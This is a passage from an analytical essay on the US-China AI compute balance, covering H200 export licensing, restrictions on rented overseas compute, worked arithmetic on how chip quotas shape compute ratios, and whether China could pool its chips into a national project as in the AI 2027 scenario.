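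The 890,000 chips in the IAPS estimate have a bigger proportional effect than the three million in McGuire's because the two estimates start from very different baselines. McGuire's statement implies that China would otherwise add up to 1.5 million H100e in 2026. The IAPS percentage implies a baseline of about 360,000 H100e at most if all the chips are H200s. That is far below the roughly 1.5 million H100e that China already had, so the IAPS baseline makes sense only as an estimate of what China would add in a year.

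The size of the cap is uncertain. IFP estimated that Nvidia made only 160,000 H100s and H200s in 2025 for all customers worldwide. Unless AMD sold an enormous number of MI325Xs, that estimate is inconsistent with nearly two million sales to American customers in one year. The two million figure would be easier to explain if it covered several years. If officials counted only a recent year, the cap might be a small fraction of 890,000. They approved 879,868 chips by May 2026, which suggests that they either used a cap close to 890,000 or did not expect the cap to limit approvals.

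The table puts the forecasts on a common scale. The world added about 10 million H100e in 2025. If annual additions grew 2.5-fold in 2026 and the United States received 78% of them, it gained about 20 million. IFP's US-to-China ratio of 21 then implies that China made about 950,000 H100e itself. The table adds licensed chips to that amount, counting each as an H200. It ignores smuggling, rented chips and any production diverted from American buyers.

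| Licensed chips reaching China in 2026 | US advantage in new compute, 8-bit | With full use of 4-bit |
|---|---|---|
| None | 21 | 49 |
| 140,000 (the most that Nvidia's licensed revenue suggests) | 18 | 43 |
| 880,000 (approved by May, and close to the IAPS cap) | 11 | 25 |
| 3 million (McGuire's case) | 5.1 | 12 |
| 3.4 million (all that companies asked to sell) | 4.6 | 11 |

Even if officials had approved every request and every chip had arrived, the American advantage would have stayed near the top of IFP's 8-bit range for unrestricted sales. Lowering it to 1.3 would have taken more than twice as many chips as companies requested, even if each extra chip for China had meant one fewer for American buyers. Chinese demand for H200s therefore looks closer to IFP's conservative scenarios than to its aggressive ones. Applications are an imperfect measure of demand, though. Some buyers may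 have asked for less because they knew about the cap, and others may have asked for more than they needed, expecting officials to cut the number.

### The case for metered sales

Supporters of limited sales, including White House officials, argued that selling a small number of chips would barely change the gap. They said the United States would decide how many chips to sell, keep the newest ones for itself and stop selling if the gap narrowed too much.

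The table partly supports this argument. Sales of 140,000 chips reduce the advantage from 21 to 18, a much smaller change than choosing a different number format makes. But the amount that officials approved would have cut the advantage nearly in half. The two sides disagree partly about what to compare the sales with. The approved chips equal only about 4% of what the United States gained in 2026, but more than 90% of what China could make for itself that year on IFP's figures.

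A limited volume of chip sales could also matter a great deal if one developer received most of the chips, which national totals would not show. IAPS calculated that 280,000 H200s would give DeepSeek as much computing power as xAI's Colossus 2 data centre had in March 2026. With 100,000, DeepSeek could in theory serve more than 800 million users a month. No developer has received a share like that so far. The large internet companies that received H200s reportedly got only about 10,000 each.

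Metering is also difficult because a government can stop future sales but can't easily recover chips already sold. According to IFP, developers have used each recent generation of chips to train frontier models for about four years, although Nvidia's faster release schedule may shorten that. A mistake in one year's quota would therefore affect the balance for several years. To set the quota well, officials would need a good estimate of China's other chip supplies, and McGuire's and IAPS's estimates alone differ by a factor of four.

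### What the forecasts missed

If read as predictions, all three forecasts overestimated how many licensed chips would arrive. Nvidia's licensed sales were less than 5% of McGuire's three million and about 16% of the IAPS cap. But McGuire had called his number possible, and IFP had modelled what would happen without quantity limits, which the January rule then imposed. The low sales therefore don't show that their arithmetic was wrong.

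The assumption that failed most clearly was that China would let its companies buy the chips. IFP knew that Beijing had banned imports of the H20 and another weakened Nvidia chip, but reasoned that the H200 was different because no Chinese chip could match it and Beijing had not restricted it. But Chinese regulators held back large-scale imports of the H200 too. In May 2026 Beijing also banned imports of some Nvidia chips, as Semafor's *China bans import of some Nvidia chips* reported. Michael Horowitz, another expert in CFR's December 2025 discussion, had pointed to early reports that China might reject the offer, as it had with the H20.

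Manufacturing was a smaller obstacle. IAPS expected that Nvidia could easily fill the quota, and the reported 600,000 H200s in Hong Kong suggest that it made much of the supply needed. Most of the effect that forecasters expected from the change in American policy now depends on whether Beijing lets the chips in. If it admitted those in Hong Kong, the American advantage in the table's 8-bit column would fall from 21 to about 13.

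The starting point of 21 to 49 was also unrealistic, because it assumed no smuggling. If smugglers brought in 300,000 H100e during 2026, the advantage would fall from 21 to 16, a larger drop than Nvidia's licensed sales caused. The 300,000 figure is an assumption, a little under half of Epoch AI's median estimate of the total smuggled through 2025.

IFP also left out rented chips. It assumed that China could use the 4-bit format only on smuggled Blackwells, but Chinese companies could also rent Blackwells in Southeast Asia. ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* reports traces of Blackwell training in six leading Chinese models from four developers. If the traces are genuine, Chinese developers already had access to some of the advantage that IFP assigned only to American ones.

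### What the November 2026 rule could remove

The rule on remote access targets these rented chips. ChinaTalk, a newsletter on China and technology, estimates that they provide roughly 1.2 million H100e, about a fifth of the compute available to Chinese companies. They make up a third of what ChinaTalk calls frontier-usable compute, which includes only chips in clusters of more than 2,000.

Other estimates of how much compute China rents vary widely. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* gives a possible range of 670,000 to 9 million H100e, with the low end more likely. In April, ChinaTalk itself had put the rented share at more than a third, and Dean's guess about late 2024 would imply nearly half. A rough check favours the newer estimate. If the world's stock kept growing 3.3-fold a year, it reached about 40 million H100e in November 2026. China's 10% share would be 4 million,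 and adding 1.2 million rented chips would bring its total to 5.2 million, 23% of it rented.

On those numbers, the American stock is about 5.5 times as large as the total that Chinese companies own at home or rent abroad. Without the rented chips, the ratio would be about 7. The rule will probably have a smaller immediate effect than that, because its penalty falls on future supplies, but its effect on growth could be larger. The sites in Batam and in Johor, Malaysia, that probably serve Chinese tenants added about 700,000 H100e between January and October 2026. ByteDance and Alibaba had also applied for 1.12 million H200s for data centres in Malaysia, Indonesia and Thailand, nearly enough to double the rented total, but officials returned the applications without acting on them.

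ChinaTalk expresses the rule's effect as a delay in when China's frontier-usable compute reaches a given level. Each 10 percentage points of rented compute that the rule stops adds slightly more than a month to the delay at the end of 2028. The six-month delay in the article's title would therefore require the rule to stop somewhat more than half of the rented compute. ChinaTalk expects the gap between the two countries' models to be narrower than this delay in compute, because Chinese developers can learn from the leader's methods and train on its models' outputs.

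The model's largest unknown is how much rented compute the rule stops, which explains about half of the spread in its results. Nearly all of the rented clusters that ChinaTalk can identify fall within the rule's legal scope, but the exemption for recommendation systems could exclude many of them. DayOne, which runs the two largest Johor sites, gets 69% of its revenue from one customer with a leading short-video platform. ChinaTalk believes this customer is ByteDance. If officials accept that most of the chips this customer rents are used only to recommend videos, the largest known supply of rented compute could continue without licences.

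Long contracts push in the same direction. Cloud companies are investing more than $21 billion in AI infrastructure in Malaysia, Indonesia and Thailand, and Chinese customers have reserved much of the capacity for five to seven years, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2026). These operators have a strong reason to seek licences, and officials will have to decide whether to let them keep their Chinese customers. Some suppliers are already pulling back. Oracle, for example, had reportedly agreed to lease 100,000 chips to Tencent for five years, but it dropped the deal shortly before the rule appeared, after American officials raised concerns, according to ChinaTalk.

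## Can a compute advantage last if the rival receives chips at a limited rate?

A compute advantage can last, and even grow, while the rival keeps receiving chips. It grows whenever the leader's stock of chips rises by a larger percentage than the rival's. A limit of a fixed number of chips therefore gets tighter every year that the leader's purchases grow, while a limit set as a share of those purchases lets the rival grow almost as fast as the leader, or faster. The American advantage will keep widening as it did in 2026 only if American purchases keep growing quickly. Those purchases depend on scarce memory, new power supplies and, increasingly, outside finance.

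### How the ratio of stocks follows the ratio of additions

Suppose the leader starts a year with a stock L and adds a, while the rival starts with R and adds b. At the end of the year, the compute ratio is:

(L + a) / (R + b)

This is a weighted average of the old stock ratio, L/R, and the year's flow ratio, a/b. The weights are the shares of old and new chips in the rival's stock at the end of the year. An average lies between the numbers being averaged, so the stock ratio always moves towards the flow ratio.

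For example, a leader with 10 million H100e adds 12.5 million in a year, and a rival with 2 million adds 1 million. The leader starts with 5 times the rival's stock and adds 12.5 times as much as the rival during the year. New chips make up a third of the rival's stock at the end of the year, so the ratio of the two stocks moves a third of the way from 5 to 12.5 and reaches 7.5.

To keep the compute ratio at 5, the rival would have needed a fifth of what the leader added, or 2.5 million H100e. The leader's advantage shrinks if the rival gets more than that and grows if it gets less. If the ratio of the leader's yearly additions to the rival's stays the same for many years, the ratio of their total stocks ends up close to it, however large the leader's head start was.

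### A worked example

The table follows the same two countries for three years. The figures are illustrative, but the leader's stock and growth rate match those in Dean's forecast for the whole world from early 2025.

| Case | Start | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Long-run ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leader's stock grows 2.25-fold a year; rival gets 1 million H100e a year | 5 | 7.5 | 12.7 | 22.8 | Keeps rising |
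| Leader's stock grows 2.25-fold a year; rival gets 30% of the leader's additions | 5 | 3.9 | 3.6 | 3.4 | 3.3 |
| Leader adds 12.5 million H100e every year; rival gets 1 million | 5 | 7.5 | 8.8 | 9.5 | 12.5 |

The 30% share gives the rival almost four times as many chips as the fixed quota in the first year and 19 times as many in the third. An official who compared the two limits using only first-year numbers would badly underestimate the later difference.

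The effect of a fixed quota depends heavily on the leader's own growth. In the third case, the rival receives the same chips as in the first, but the leader ends up with less than half the advantage because its own additions of compute have stopped growing.

The rival's compute keeps growing even when the ratio rises. With the fixed quota, the rival reaches the leader's starting stock of 10 million H100e after eight years. With the 30% share, it does so during the second year. If a dangerous capability requires a certain amount of compute, when the rival reaches that amount may matter more than the ratio. Improvements in software efficiency bring that date forward.

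### What happens when old chips retire

Projects retire chips that fail or become too expensive to run compared with newer ones. If both sides retire the same fraction of their stock each year, the stock ratio still moves towards the flow ratio, and it does so faster than it would without retirements because old chips make up less of each stock.

Suppose a fifth of each side's chips retire every year and the additions stay as they were. After three years, the fixed quota gives a ratio of about 29 instead of 23. If the leader's additions are flat, the ratio is 10.3 instead of 9.5. With the 30% share, the ratio hardly changes, because it was already near its long-run value.

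Retirement also limits how large a stock the rival can build from a fixed quota. The stock stops growing once the rival retires as many chips each year as it receives. With a quota of 1 million H100e a year and a fifth of the stock retiring each year, that happens at 5 million H100e.

Retirements have only a small effect on the world's total, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, because chips from the last two years make up most of it. That reasoning holds for a fast-growing leader but not for a rival on a fixed quota. In the first case of the worked example, chips from before the quota make up 9% of the leader's stock after three years but 40% of the rival's. A country short of chips would probably run its old ones for longer, though, which would reduce the effect of retirements.

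### Comparing ways to set the limit

The next table shows five kinds of limit on the rival's chip supply when the leader's stock grows 2.25-fold a year, ignoring chip retirement. All but the last allow the rival 1 million H100e in the first year.

| Limit | Rival's additions in years 1, 2 and 3 (millions of H100e) | Ratio after three years |
|---|---|---|
| One sale, never repeated | 1, 0, 0 | 38 |
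| A percentage of US sales of one ageing chip | 1, 0.25, 0.06 | 34 |
| Fixed yearly quota | 1, 1, 1 | 23 |
| 8% of everything the leader adds | 1, 2.3, 5.1 | 11 |
| Older chips only, in any quantity | 2.4, 5.5, 12.3 | 5.1 |

**A cap tied to an ageing chip.** The January 2026 rule, which limits a seller's exports to half its US sales, is a cap of this kind if officials count only recent sales of the same model. The table assumes that American purchases of the chip fall by three quarters a year, but they can fall faster. Epoch AI estimates that worldwide spending on the H100 and H200 fell from about $17 billion in the last quarter of 2024 to $0.6 billion a year later, when buyers spent $32 billion on the GB300. A cap based on such sales would shrink to almost nothing without any new decision. If officials instead count all past sales, the cap is a single allowance that hardly grows, more like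 a one-off sale.

Nvidia had about 700,000 H200s in stock when Chinese companies ordered more than 2 million for 2026, according to a Reuters report relayed by the Hungarian newspaper Világgazdaság in *Trump hatalmasat vált* (2026). Selling only that inventory would have been close to a one-off sale. How long such a sale reduces the leader's advantage depends on the rival's other supplies. If the rival in the example could already grow its compute 2.25-fold a year by other means, an extra million H100e would lower the leader's advantage by 18% after one year but only 4% after three. The sale would therefore matter much more if takeoff began in the first year than in the third.

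**A performance threshold** limits how powerful each chip can be, but the buyer can make up for slower chips by buying more of them. Del Sozzo and colleagues calculated that allowing H200 sales cut the gap in total processing performance (TPP) between the best American chip and the best exportable one from 23.6-fold to 3.54-fold, and the gap per dollar from 5.16-fold to 2.57-fold.

The last row of the table assumes that the leader spends twice as much as the rival and gets 2.57 times as much computing power per dollar, so the leader's total stays near 5 times the rival's. IFP estimates a smaller per-dollar advantage over a rival using the H200, about 1.45 times at 8-bit precision, which would lower the ratio to about 3. The result depends mainly on how much money the rival has, which an exporting government can't control.

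A threshold fixed at today's level gets stricter as chips improve. With 16-bit speed doubling every 1.43 years, a 3.54-fold gap would double in about 17 months. A threshold that rises with the frontier keeps the gap roughly constant.

In November 2026, President Trump suggested a threshold that would move as newer chips come out. He said he would allow sales of Blackwell chips to China "in two years or three years" because something newer would have replaced them, according to The Straits Times' *Trump suggests US can sell Blackwell chips to China in future*. Nvidia's B200, a Blackwell chip, began shipping in quantity at the end of 2024, so China would get it four or five years later. At the historical rate of improvement, the best American chip would then be roughly 7 to 11 times as fast as the B200.

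The remark is not a policy, and Trump's term ends in January 2029, so a three-year wait would leave the decision to his successor. Congress may also decide first. The AI Overwatch Act, a bill to stop Nvidia from selling Blackwells to China, had reached the final negotiations over the annual defence legislation.

Such a policy would also depend on Nvidia still making the chips. By late 2028, few American customers may want new Blackwells. Nvidia would then have to keep making them mostly for China, using memory and packaging that it could put into newer chips. China could therefore end up with very few Blackwells even if the threshold seems to allow unlimited sales.

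### How fast can the leader keep growing?

A fixed quota becomes tighter only if the leader keeps buying more chips. So far it has, although growth in the world's quarterly additions of compute fell from roughly sixfold in 2023 to the later 2.5-fold rate, according to Epoch AI. Growth may have slowed further since, but the change is not statistically significant and could be a lull before Nvidia's Rubin chips arrive in volume. By contrast, Epoch AI estimates that Broadcom, which helps Google produce its chips, doubled its shipments of them between the second and third quarters of 2026, to 2 million H100e.

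#### Packaging, memory and wafers

Dean forecast that chips would become about 1.35 times as efficient each year and that factories would produce about 1.65 times as much chip area, which together give growth of a little over 2.2-fold a year. He expected packaging (joining processors to their memory) and high-bandwidth memory to limit growth in chip area to about 1.65-fold a year through 2027. After that, he expected a shortage of wafers, the silicon discs on which factories make chips, to cut it to about 1.25-fold. Compute additions would then grow only about 1.7-fold a year.

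According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026), Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon used nearly all of TSMC's advanced packaging capacity in late 2024 and early 2025. TSMC then expanded, and memory became the tightest constraint. All three large memory makers have effectively sold out, and Epoch AI expects the shortage to last through 2027. Some customers have reportedly offered to pay for new production lines at the memory maker SK Hynix.

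Wafers have been easier to get. The four companies used only about 11% of the world's most advanced wafers in 2024 and 2025, so they could outbid phone and computer makers for more. That gets harder as AI takes a larger share and as Rubin moves to a newer manufacturing process.

Supply can keep growing during a shortage. The total memory bandwidth of AI chips shipped has grown 4.0- to 4.5-fold a year, according to Epoch AI. But buyers would have taken even more, so every gigabyte that goes into one chip is unavailable for another.

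Chips made for China use memory that could go into chips for American buyers. An H200 has 141 gigabytes of memory, and a B300 (about 2.25 H100e) has 288, so the memory in one new H200 could have provided about 1.1 H100e in B300s. Making a million H200s for China would therefore deprive American buyers of about 1.1 million H100e, or 5% of the compute the United States gained in 2026. Officials could check the licensing condition on American supply by converting chip sales into the memory, packaging and wafers they use, as Epoch AI's *AI chip components documentation* suggests. Chips already in stock would easily meet that condition.

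#### Power and building time

In the worked example, the leader adds 63 million H100e in the third year. Dean projected that each H100e would use 550 watts and cost $15,000 in total in 2027. At those rates, the added chips would draw about 35 gigawatts and cost about $950 billion. The Anthropic-Amazon data centre in New Carlisle has 1.1 gigawatts of power and about 700,000 H100e, according to Epoch AI, so the new chips would need as much power as about 32 such sites. New Carlisle cost about $50,000 per H100e, over three times Dean's projection, so the example relies on newer chips being much cheaper to deploy.

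Larger projects also take longer. In an analysis of lead times, Epoch AI estimated that each tenfold increase in compute adds about a year between planning a project and using it.

| What the developer needs | Typical lead time |
|---|---|
| Rented chips | Almost none |
| Tens of thousands of purchased chips | Half a year |
| A new data centre | 1–2 years |
| A very large data centre or power plant | 2–3 years |
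| A new cutting-edge chip factory | 4–5 years |

OpenAI then had compute worth a little over $15 billion, and that value was growing about 2.2-fold a year. If that trend continued, OpenAI would have a trillion-dollar cluster around 2030. Longer lead times would delay this to about 2035, which implies that the value of its compute would grow only about 1.5-fold a year on average.

The predicted slowdown was not obvious by late 2026. According to Epoch AI, the record for the largest single data centre doubled every seven months from August 2024, and worldwide additions kept growing. Developers can also build faster than usual, as xAI did when it finished its first Colossus data centre in 122 days. Epoch AI acknowledged that each tenfold increase might add only four months. The argument is still plausible for chip factories, because developers have not yet needed enough chips to test how fast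 the industry can build new factories.

Delays between delivery and use hurt the faster-growing side more. If chips take six months to install in both countries, the ratio of the leader's working compute to the rival's is the ratio of their delivered compute six months earlier. In the fixed-quota case, the leader would have about 17 times the rival's working compute after three years, instead of 23 times.

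#### Money

Limited funding may slow compute growth sooner than limited factory capacity does. Capital spending by Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle has grown about 70% a year since 2023, while their operating cash flow has grown 23% a year, according to Epoch AI. On those trends, their spending would exceed their operating cash flow around the third quarter of 2026. Oracle's spending already did when Epoch AI made the estimate, and Microsoft's would not until 2028.

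A company that crosses the line can keep buying by borrowing or selling shares. The Decoder reported that Alphabet had already raised $85 billion by selling shares. All five companies are still profitable, but they now need lenders and investors to believe in future AI revenue. If they lose confidence, purchases could slow faster than they would from a memory shortage.

Forecasters expect spending to grow much more slowly than it has recently. Vanguard's *Hyperscaler capital expenditures (actual and consensus)* gives $777 billion for 2026, about $1.1 trillion for 2027 and between $1.1 trillion and $1.2 trillion a year through 2030. Even flat spending would buy more computing power each year if chips kept getting cheaper. Dean projected that the cost of an H100e would fall from $20,000 in 2026 to $15,000 in 2027. If costs kept falling at that rate, the computing power added each year would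 grow about 1.9-fold in 2027 and roughly 1.3-fold a year afterwards.

Analysts have been too cautious before. Their consensus forecast for 2026 AI spending rose from about $485 billion in January to $730 billion in July, according to The Next Web (2026). The flat forecasts after 2027 may reflect the same caution more than any plan to stop expanding.

These possibilities change the worked example as follows. The leader adds 12.5 million H100e in the first year in every row.

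| Yearly growth in the leader's additions | Ratio after three years, fixed quota of 1 million | Ratio after three years, 30% share |
|---|---|---|
| 2.25-fold | 23 | 3.4 |
| 1.7-fold (Dean's wafer limit) | 16 | 3.5 |
| 1.33-fold (flat spending, falling costs) | 12 | 3.5 |
| None | 9.5 | 3.6 |

Under the fixed quota, the leader's advantage nearly doubles even if its additions never grow again. With the 30% share, faster growth in the leader's additions makes its advantage fall slightly faster towards 3.3.

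A single developer's compute can grow faster than its country's for a while if the developer takes a bigger share of the chips. OpenAI and Anthropic have done this, but Epoch AI expects their growth to depend more on total chip production once their shares are large.

### When does the American advantage grow, hold or shrink?

The same test works for the United States and China. Including rented chips, the ratio of US to Chinese compute stock was about 5.5 in November 2026. The United States gained about 20 million H100e that year, so Chinese companies would have needed to gain about 3.6 million to keep the ratio at 5.5.

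They probably gained less. A generous estimate is 2.6 million: 1.5 million from domestic supply (the most that McGuire's forecast implies), 140,000 under licence, an assumed 300,000 smuggled, and 700,000 at the Southeast Asian sites that probably serve Chinese tenants. On that estimate, the flow ratio was about 7.6, so the American advantage was growing. It would still have grown, but more slowly, if Beijing had let in the 600,000 H200s reported to be in Hong Kong.

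For 2027, the amount China would need depends on American growth.

| US additions in 2027 | Chinese additions that keep the ratio at 5.5 | Compared with China's 2.6 million in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 50 million (the 2.5-fold trend continues) | 9.1 million | 3.4 times |
| 38 million (spending follows the consensus) | 6.9 million | 2.6 times |
| 27 million (flat spending, falling costs) | 4.8 million | 1.8 times |
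| 20 million (no growth) | 3.6 million | 1.4 times |

Suppose the United States sold China 3 million H200s in 2027 and China's other supplies stayed at 2.6 million. With that total of 5.6 million, the American advantage would grow in the first two rows and shrink in the last two. If China's other supplies doubled, the advantage would grow only in the first row. An official who sets a quota in advance is therefore relying on forecasts of both American spending and Chinese supply, and the safest quota would be one that officials could cut if either forecast turned out wrong.

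All of this assumes that the limit works. Del Sozzo and colleagues doubt that a gap created by export controls can last, citing Britain's failed attempt to keep its textile machinery from spreading during the Industrial Revolution. The comparison fits Chinese chip-making better than smuggling, because a country that learns to build the machines no longer needs imports. A mill owner who obtained one machine could copy it, but a smuggled chip adds only its own computing power. Smugglers who brought in 300,000 H100e every year would have supplied 8% of what China needed to add in 2026 to hold the ratio. The same shipments would supply 3% in 2027 if American additions stayed on trend.

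## What changes if a state pools its chips in one national project?

A country with much less compute than its rival can still build a project nearly as large as the rival's biggest if it takes chips from its other users. China does this in *AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025. The United States has five times as much compute as China overall, but its largest AI project has only 1.5 to 2 times as much as China's. By early December 2026 there was little sign of a real Chinese project like this. The Chinese government was linking data centres into a national network, but mainly to offer their capacity to thousands of separate users.

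### How much of a country's compute one developer gets

In late 2024 Google owned about 21% of the world's AI compute, by Dean's estimate, but used 30% of it to develop advanced AI. Most of the rest ran recommendation systems. Google was therefore using about 6% of the world total for AI development. OpenAI, which rented its chips, had 5%. Smaller companies that rented from cloud providers used around 40% in total, about half of it in the United States.

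Chinese users had 14% of the world total, including the chips they used in other countries, and Dean guessed that a fifth of this went to advanced AI development. Several rival companies shared that fifth, about 3% of the world total. *Why America Wins*, AI Futures Project's follow-up to its scenario, put DeepSeek's share at barely 1%.

Dean's forecast has China devoting 90% of its compute to AI development by the end of 2027. The remaining 10% would still be about 1.3 million H100e, because the world's compute grows about twelvefold from 2024 to 2027. All of China's other uses had just under 1 million H100e in 2024, so Chinese internet companies could keep existing services running, though they would have little room to grow.

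Export controls that kept China's chip stock nearly flat would give it a stronger reason to pool its chips, but would also make pooling much more disruptive. Suppose a government sends 80% of new chips to one project and leaves the old ones where they are. If the national stock doubles in a year, the project ends the year with 40% of it. If the stock grows by only a fifth, the project ends up with 13%, and the government would have to take working chips from their owners to give it much more.

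### The AI 2027 scenario

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) describes a scenario in which China nationalises its AI research in mid-2026. Companies first share ideas. By the end of the year they also share model weights and divide work among their data centres, with one site training a new model while another runs experiments. The government builds a huge data centre at the Tianwan nuclear power plant and sends it more than 80% of the country's new chips.

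AI Futures Project estimated that in 2024 the United States had 75% of the world's advanced AI chips, China 15% and everyone else 10%, and it expected these shares to last through 2027. In its scenario, China pools two thirds of its chips, or 10% of the world total. American companies stay separate, but the largest grows to hold between 15% and 20% of the world total, which is 1.5 to 2 times China's pooled share.

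The scenario's Chinese project stays three to six months behind through 2028. AI Futures Project doesn't calculate this lag from the compute ratio, but doing so gives a similar answer. Dean expected the leading company's compute to grow 3.4-fold a year. At that rate, a project with two thirds of the leader's compute is about four months behind in compute, and one with half is about seven months behind.

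Theft also keeps the scenario's lag short. China steals the weights of a leading American model in early 2027 and uses the model to speed up its own research. By August its project is only two months behind, but it is progressing at less than half the American speed. By then AI has made American research at least ten times as fast as it would be with humans alone, so a two-month lag amounts to at least 20 months of algorithmic progress at the human-only pace.

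### Which assumptions matter most

The next table changes the scenario's assumptions one at a time. Shares are percentages of world compute. The last column uses Dean's 3.4-fold growth and measures the delay in compute only, so it leaves out theft, copying and differences in research skill.

| Case | China's largest project | Largest US project | Compute ratio | Delay in compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
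| Scenario | 10% | 15–20% | 1.5–2 | 4–7 months |
| China pools half its chips instead of two thirds | 7.5% | 15–20% | 2–2.7 | 7–10 months |
| China has 10% of world compute instead of 15% | 6.7% | 15–20% | 2.3–3 | 8–11 months |
| China doesn't pool | 2% | 15–20% | 7.5–10 | 20–23 months |
| The largest US company doesn't increase its share | 10% | 10–15% | 1–1.5 | 0–4 months |
| The United States pools too | 10% | 50% | 5 | 16 months |

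The 2% figure assumes that China's four largest internet companies evenly split the 8% of world compute that Dean expected them to own in 2027. On these numbers, pooling gives China's leading developer five times as much compute, equivalent to about 16 months of growth. No plausible change in chip sales would increase one developer's compute as much in a single year. But China can only do this once, because after the project has most of the country's chips, its compute can grow no faster than the national supply.

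AI Futures Project calls its assumptions conservative because the American lead would grow if the United States enforced its controls better or pooled more, or if China pooled less or more slowly. Those assumptions are conservative, but the one in the fifth row favors the United States. The scenario depends on the leading American company outgrowing its domestic competitors. If several companies stayed about equal in size, a unified Chinese project could match any one of them.

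Pooling American chips would restore the national ratio of 5. In the scenario, the White House prepares to seize trailing companies' data centres and give them to the leader under the Defense Production Act, a Cold War law that lets the government direct private industry. This would raise the leader's share of world compute from 20% to 50%. In their notes to the scenario, Kokotajlo and Lifland expect severe political and legal problems if the companies' chief executives resist, though the government might persuade them to cooperate by giving them a role in the project.

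The threat of the United States pooling its chips may matter even if it never does so. A Chinese government that wants to pool its own chips to catch up has to consider whether the United States would respond in kind, which would leave China further behind than the scenario's 1.5 to 2. China's pooling would also give Washington a reason to tighten the export controls, as happens in the scenario.

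### What makes pooling difficult

#### Different chips and distant sites

The chips in a large training run must keep exchanging results, so slower chips delay the rest. China's stock includes several generations of Nvidia chips, Huawei's Ascend chips and other domestic designs, and Kokotajlo and Lifland note that these different chips are hard to connect efficiently. Chinese chips also can't use CUDA, the Nvidia software that most AI code relies on, so engineers would have to maintain separate versions of their training code.

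These problems reduce how much useful work a project gets from its chips. If the Chinese project got three quarters as much from each unit of compute as the American leader, an American lead of 1.5 to 2 times would become an effective lead of 2 to 2.7 times. The scenario makes these problems easy for China to solve, because the stolen American model fixes most of the software within about a month. Without that model, Chinese engineers might take much longer.

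A project can avoid some of the trouble by keeping each type of chip together. Graylin (2026) reports in *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* that Huawei's Atlas 950 SuperPoD, for example, links up to 8,192 Ascend 950 chips into a single system. The project could train its largest model on the best matching chips and use older ones to generate data, test ideas or run AI researchers, which needs much less communication between sites. Experiments and AI researchers could use a growing share of compute as takeoff approaches, and a mixed stock would hamper them less than it hampers a single giant training run.

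Money can partly overcome the distance between sites. In the scenario, the leading American company spends billions of dollars on fibre-optic cable to link its campuses, so that they can exchange huge amounts of data. A Chinese project could link its biggest sites in the same way, but it would gain little from connecting hundreds of small ones. This is one reason Kokotajlo and Lifland assume that only about half of China's compute joins the project in 2026.

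#### Companies and their customers

Chinese companies would lose business by giving up chips. China had 602 million users of generative AI at the end of 2025 (Global Times, *China ranks second globally in intelligent computing power*, 2026). By the end of March 2026 it was processing more than 140 trillion tokens a day, over 1,000 times as many as in early 2024 (Global Times, *Inner Mongolia accelerates computing power network construction to boost AI, digital economy*). If the government froze the compute available for these services, it would give up some of the fastest growth in the economy and work against its own official goal of spreading AI through that economy.

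Pooling idle chips would disrupt less existing work than pooling chips already in use. Balavadze (2026) reports in *China's AI Strategy* that data centres built under China's programme to move computing inland typically use only 20–30% of their capacity, but this doesn't mean that frontier chips are idle. Many local governments built data centres before they had customers, and some sites have too much delay for services that must respond instantly, though that delay would matter less for research. If the idle machines are mostly old or scattered, they would add more to the national total than to a frontier project.

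#### Chips from abroad

A national project would have trouble using rented chips, which make up roughly 23% of the compute available to Chinese companies. The November 2026 rule restricts such rentals, and few governments would put their most secret research in a foreign data centre anyway.

Licensed chips have a similar problem. If Tencent or Baidu handed its H200s to a state project, the transfer could break the licence terms and lead officials to refuse further sales.

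#### Security

Concentrating a project in one place makes it easier to guard against spies but also easier to attack. In the scenario, the Pentagon plans strikes on Chinese data centres, and China leaves sites without strong security out of the project because it fears American cyberattacks. By August 2027, about 60% of China's compute is at Tianwan, and another 15% is used elsewhere for the project's less sensitive tasks.

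### China's national computing network

China's government plans to unify the country's compute, but on a different timetable and for a different purpose. Gao Wen, director of Peng Cheng Laboratory, described the plan's three stages at a conference in July 2026, according to China Daily's *National computing grid to become 'public utility'* (2026).

1. The government lists the country's computing resources in a database that updates in real time. Gao said that about 70% of this work was complete.
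2. Over the next five years, the network begins to coordinate tasks within companies or between companies that cooperate.
3. Tasks move freely among providers, without users knowing where the work happens. Gao said this could take one or two decades.

The scenario's companies reach something like the second stage within months. Balavadze reports that the industry ministry and the three state telecom companies have a faster official target for part of the plan. They aim to make computing centres across the country work together by 2028, which is still two years after the scenario's project begins.

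Much less compute is available through the network than its database lists. At the end of 2025 China had 1.59 million petaflops of AI computing capacity (one petaflop is a thousand trillion operations a second), but the national platform could assign work to only 110,000 of them, or 7%. That is about 110,000 H100 equivalents, assuming the official figures refer to 16-bit calculations.

The network has grown since then. A site in Zhengzhou that came online in 2026 offers more than 100,000 AI chips, the largest domestic pool on the national supercomputing internet since its launch (Global Times' *China's national supercomputing internet 'core node' goes online* (2026)). But the site supplies these chips to outside users, and a related national marketplace connects more than 10,000 business users with over 200 providers (Xinhua's *China builds national computing network as key pillar of new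 infrastructure* (2026)). Both spread compute among more users, whereas a national AI project would take it away from most of them.

China's investment plan also covers data centres all over the country. Bloomberg reported that China would spend about 2 trillion yuan ($295 billion) on data centres over five years and buy at least 80% of technology such as AI chips from domestic suppliers, according to Lenta.ru's *Партнер России потратит почти 300 миллиардов долларов на развитие ИИ* (2026). That is about $59 billion a year, a twelfth of the $725 billion that American companies planned to spend in 2026, although building is cheaper in China. If China spent it all on a single project, $59 billion a year would fund a very large one.

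The same network could still make pooling easier later. Officials now know where most of the chips are, and they are developing software to move work between sites. If Chinese leaders decided they needed a national project, they could start with this inventory instead of asking each company what it owned.

They could also act faster by using their control over imports. The 600,000 H200s reportedly waiting in Hong Kong equal about 15% of China's estimated stock in November 2026. If Beijing were willing to risk an American response, it could release the chips only to buyers who agree to lend them to one developer.

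### Steps in the United States

American officials have discussed more control over AI companies but have not proposed combining the companies' chips. President Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force in October 2026 to coordinate government policy. It has 120 days to report on matters such as cybersecurity and standards for advanced models, according to Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*. After a meeting with government officials in early December, AI companies were preparing internal safety teams, outside audits and an independent oversight board, according to iDNES.cz's *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?* (2026).

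These steps leave development to competing companies. When the Justice Department set up its own task force in November, Attorney General Todd Blanche said development would "continue to be powered by American innovators" (Engadget's *DOJ just launched something called the Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026)).

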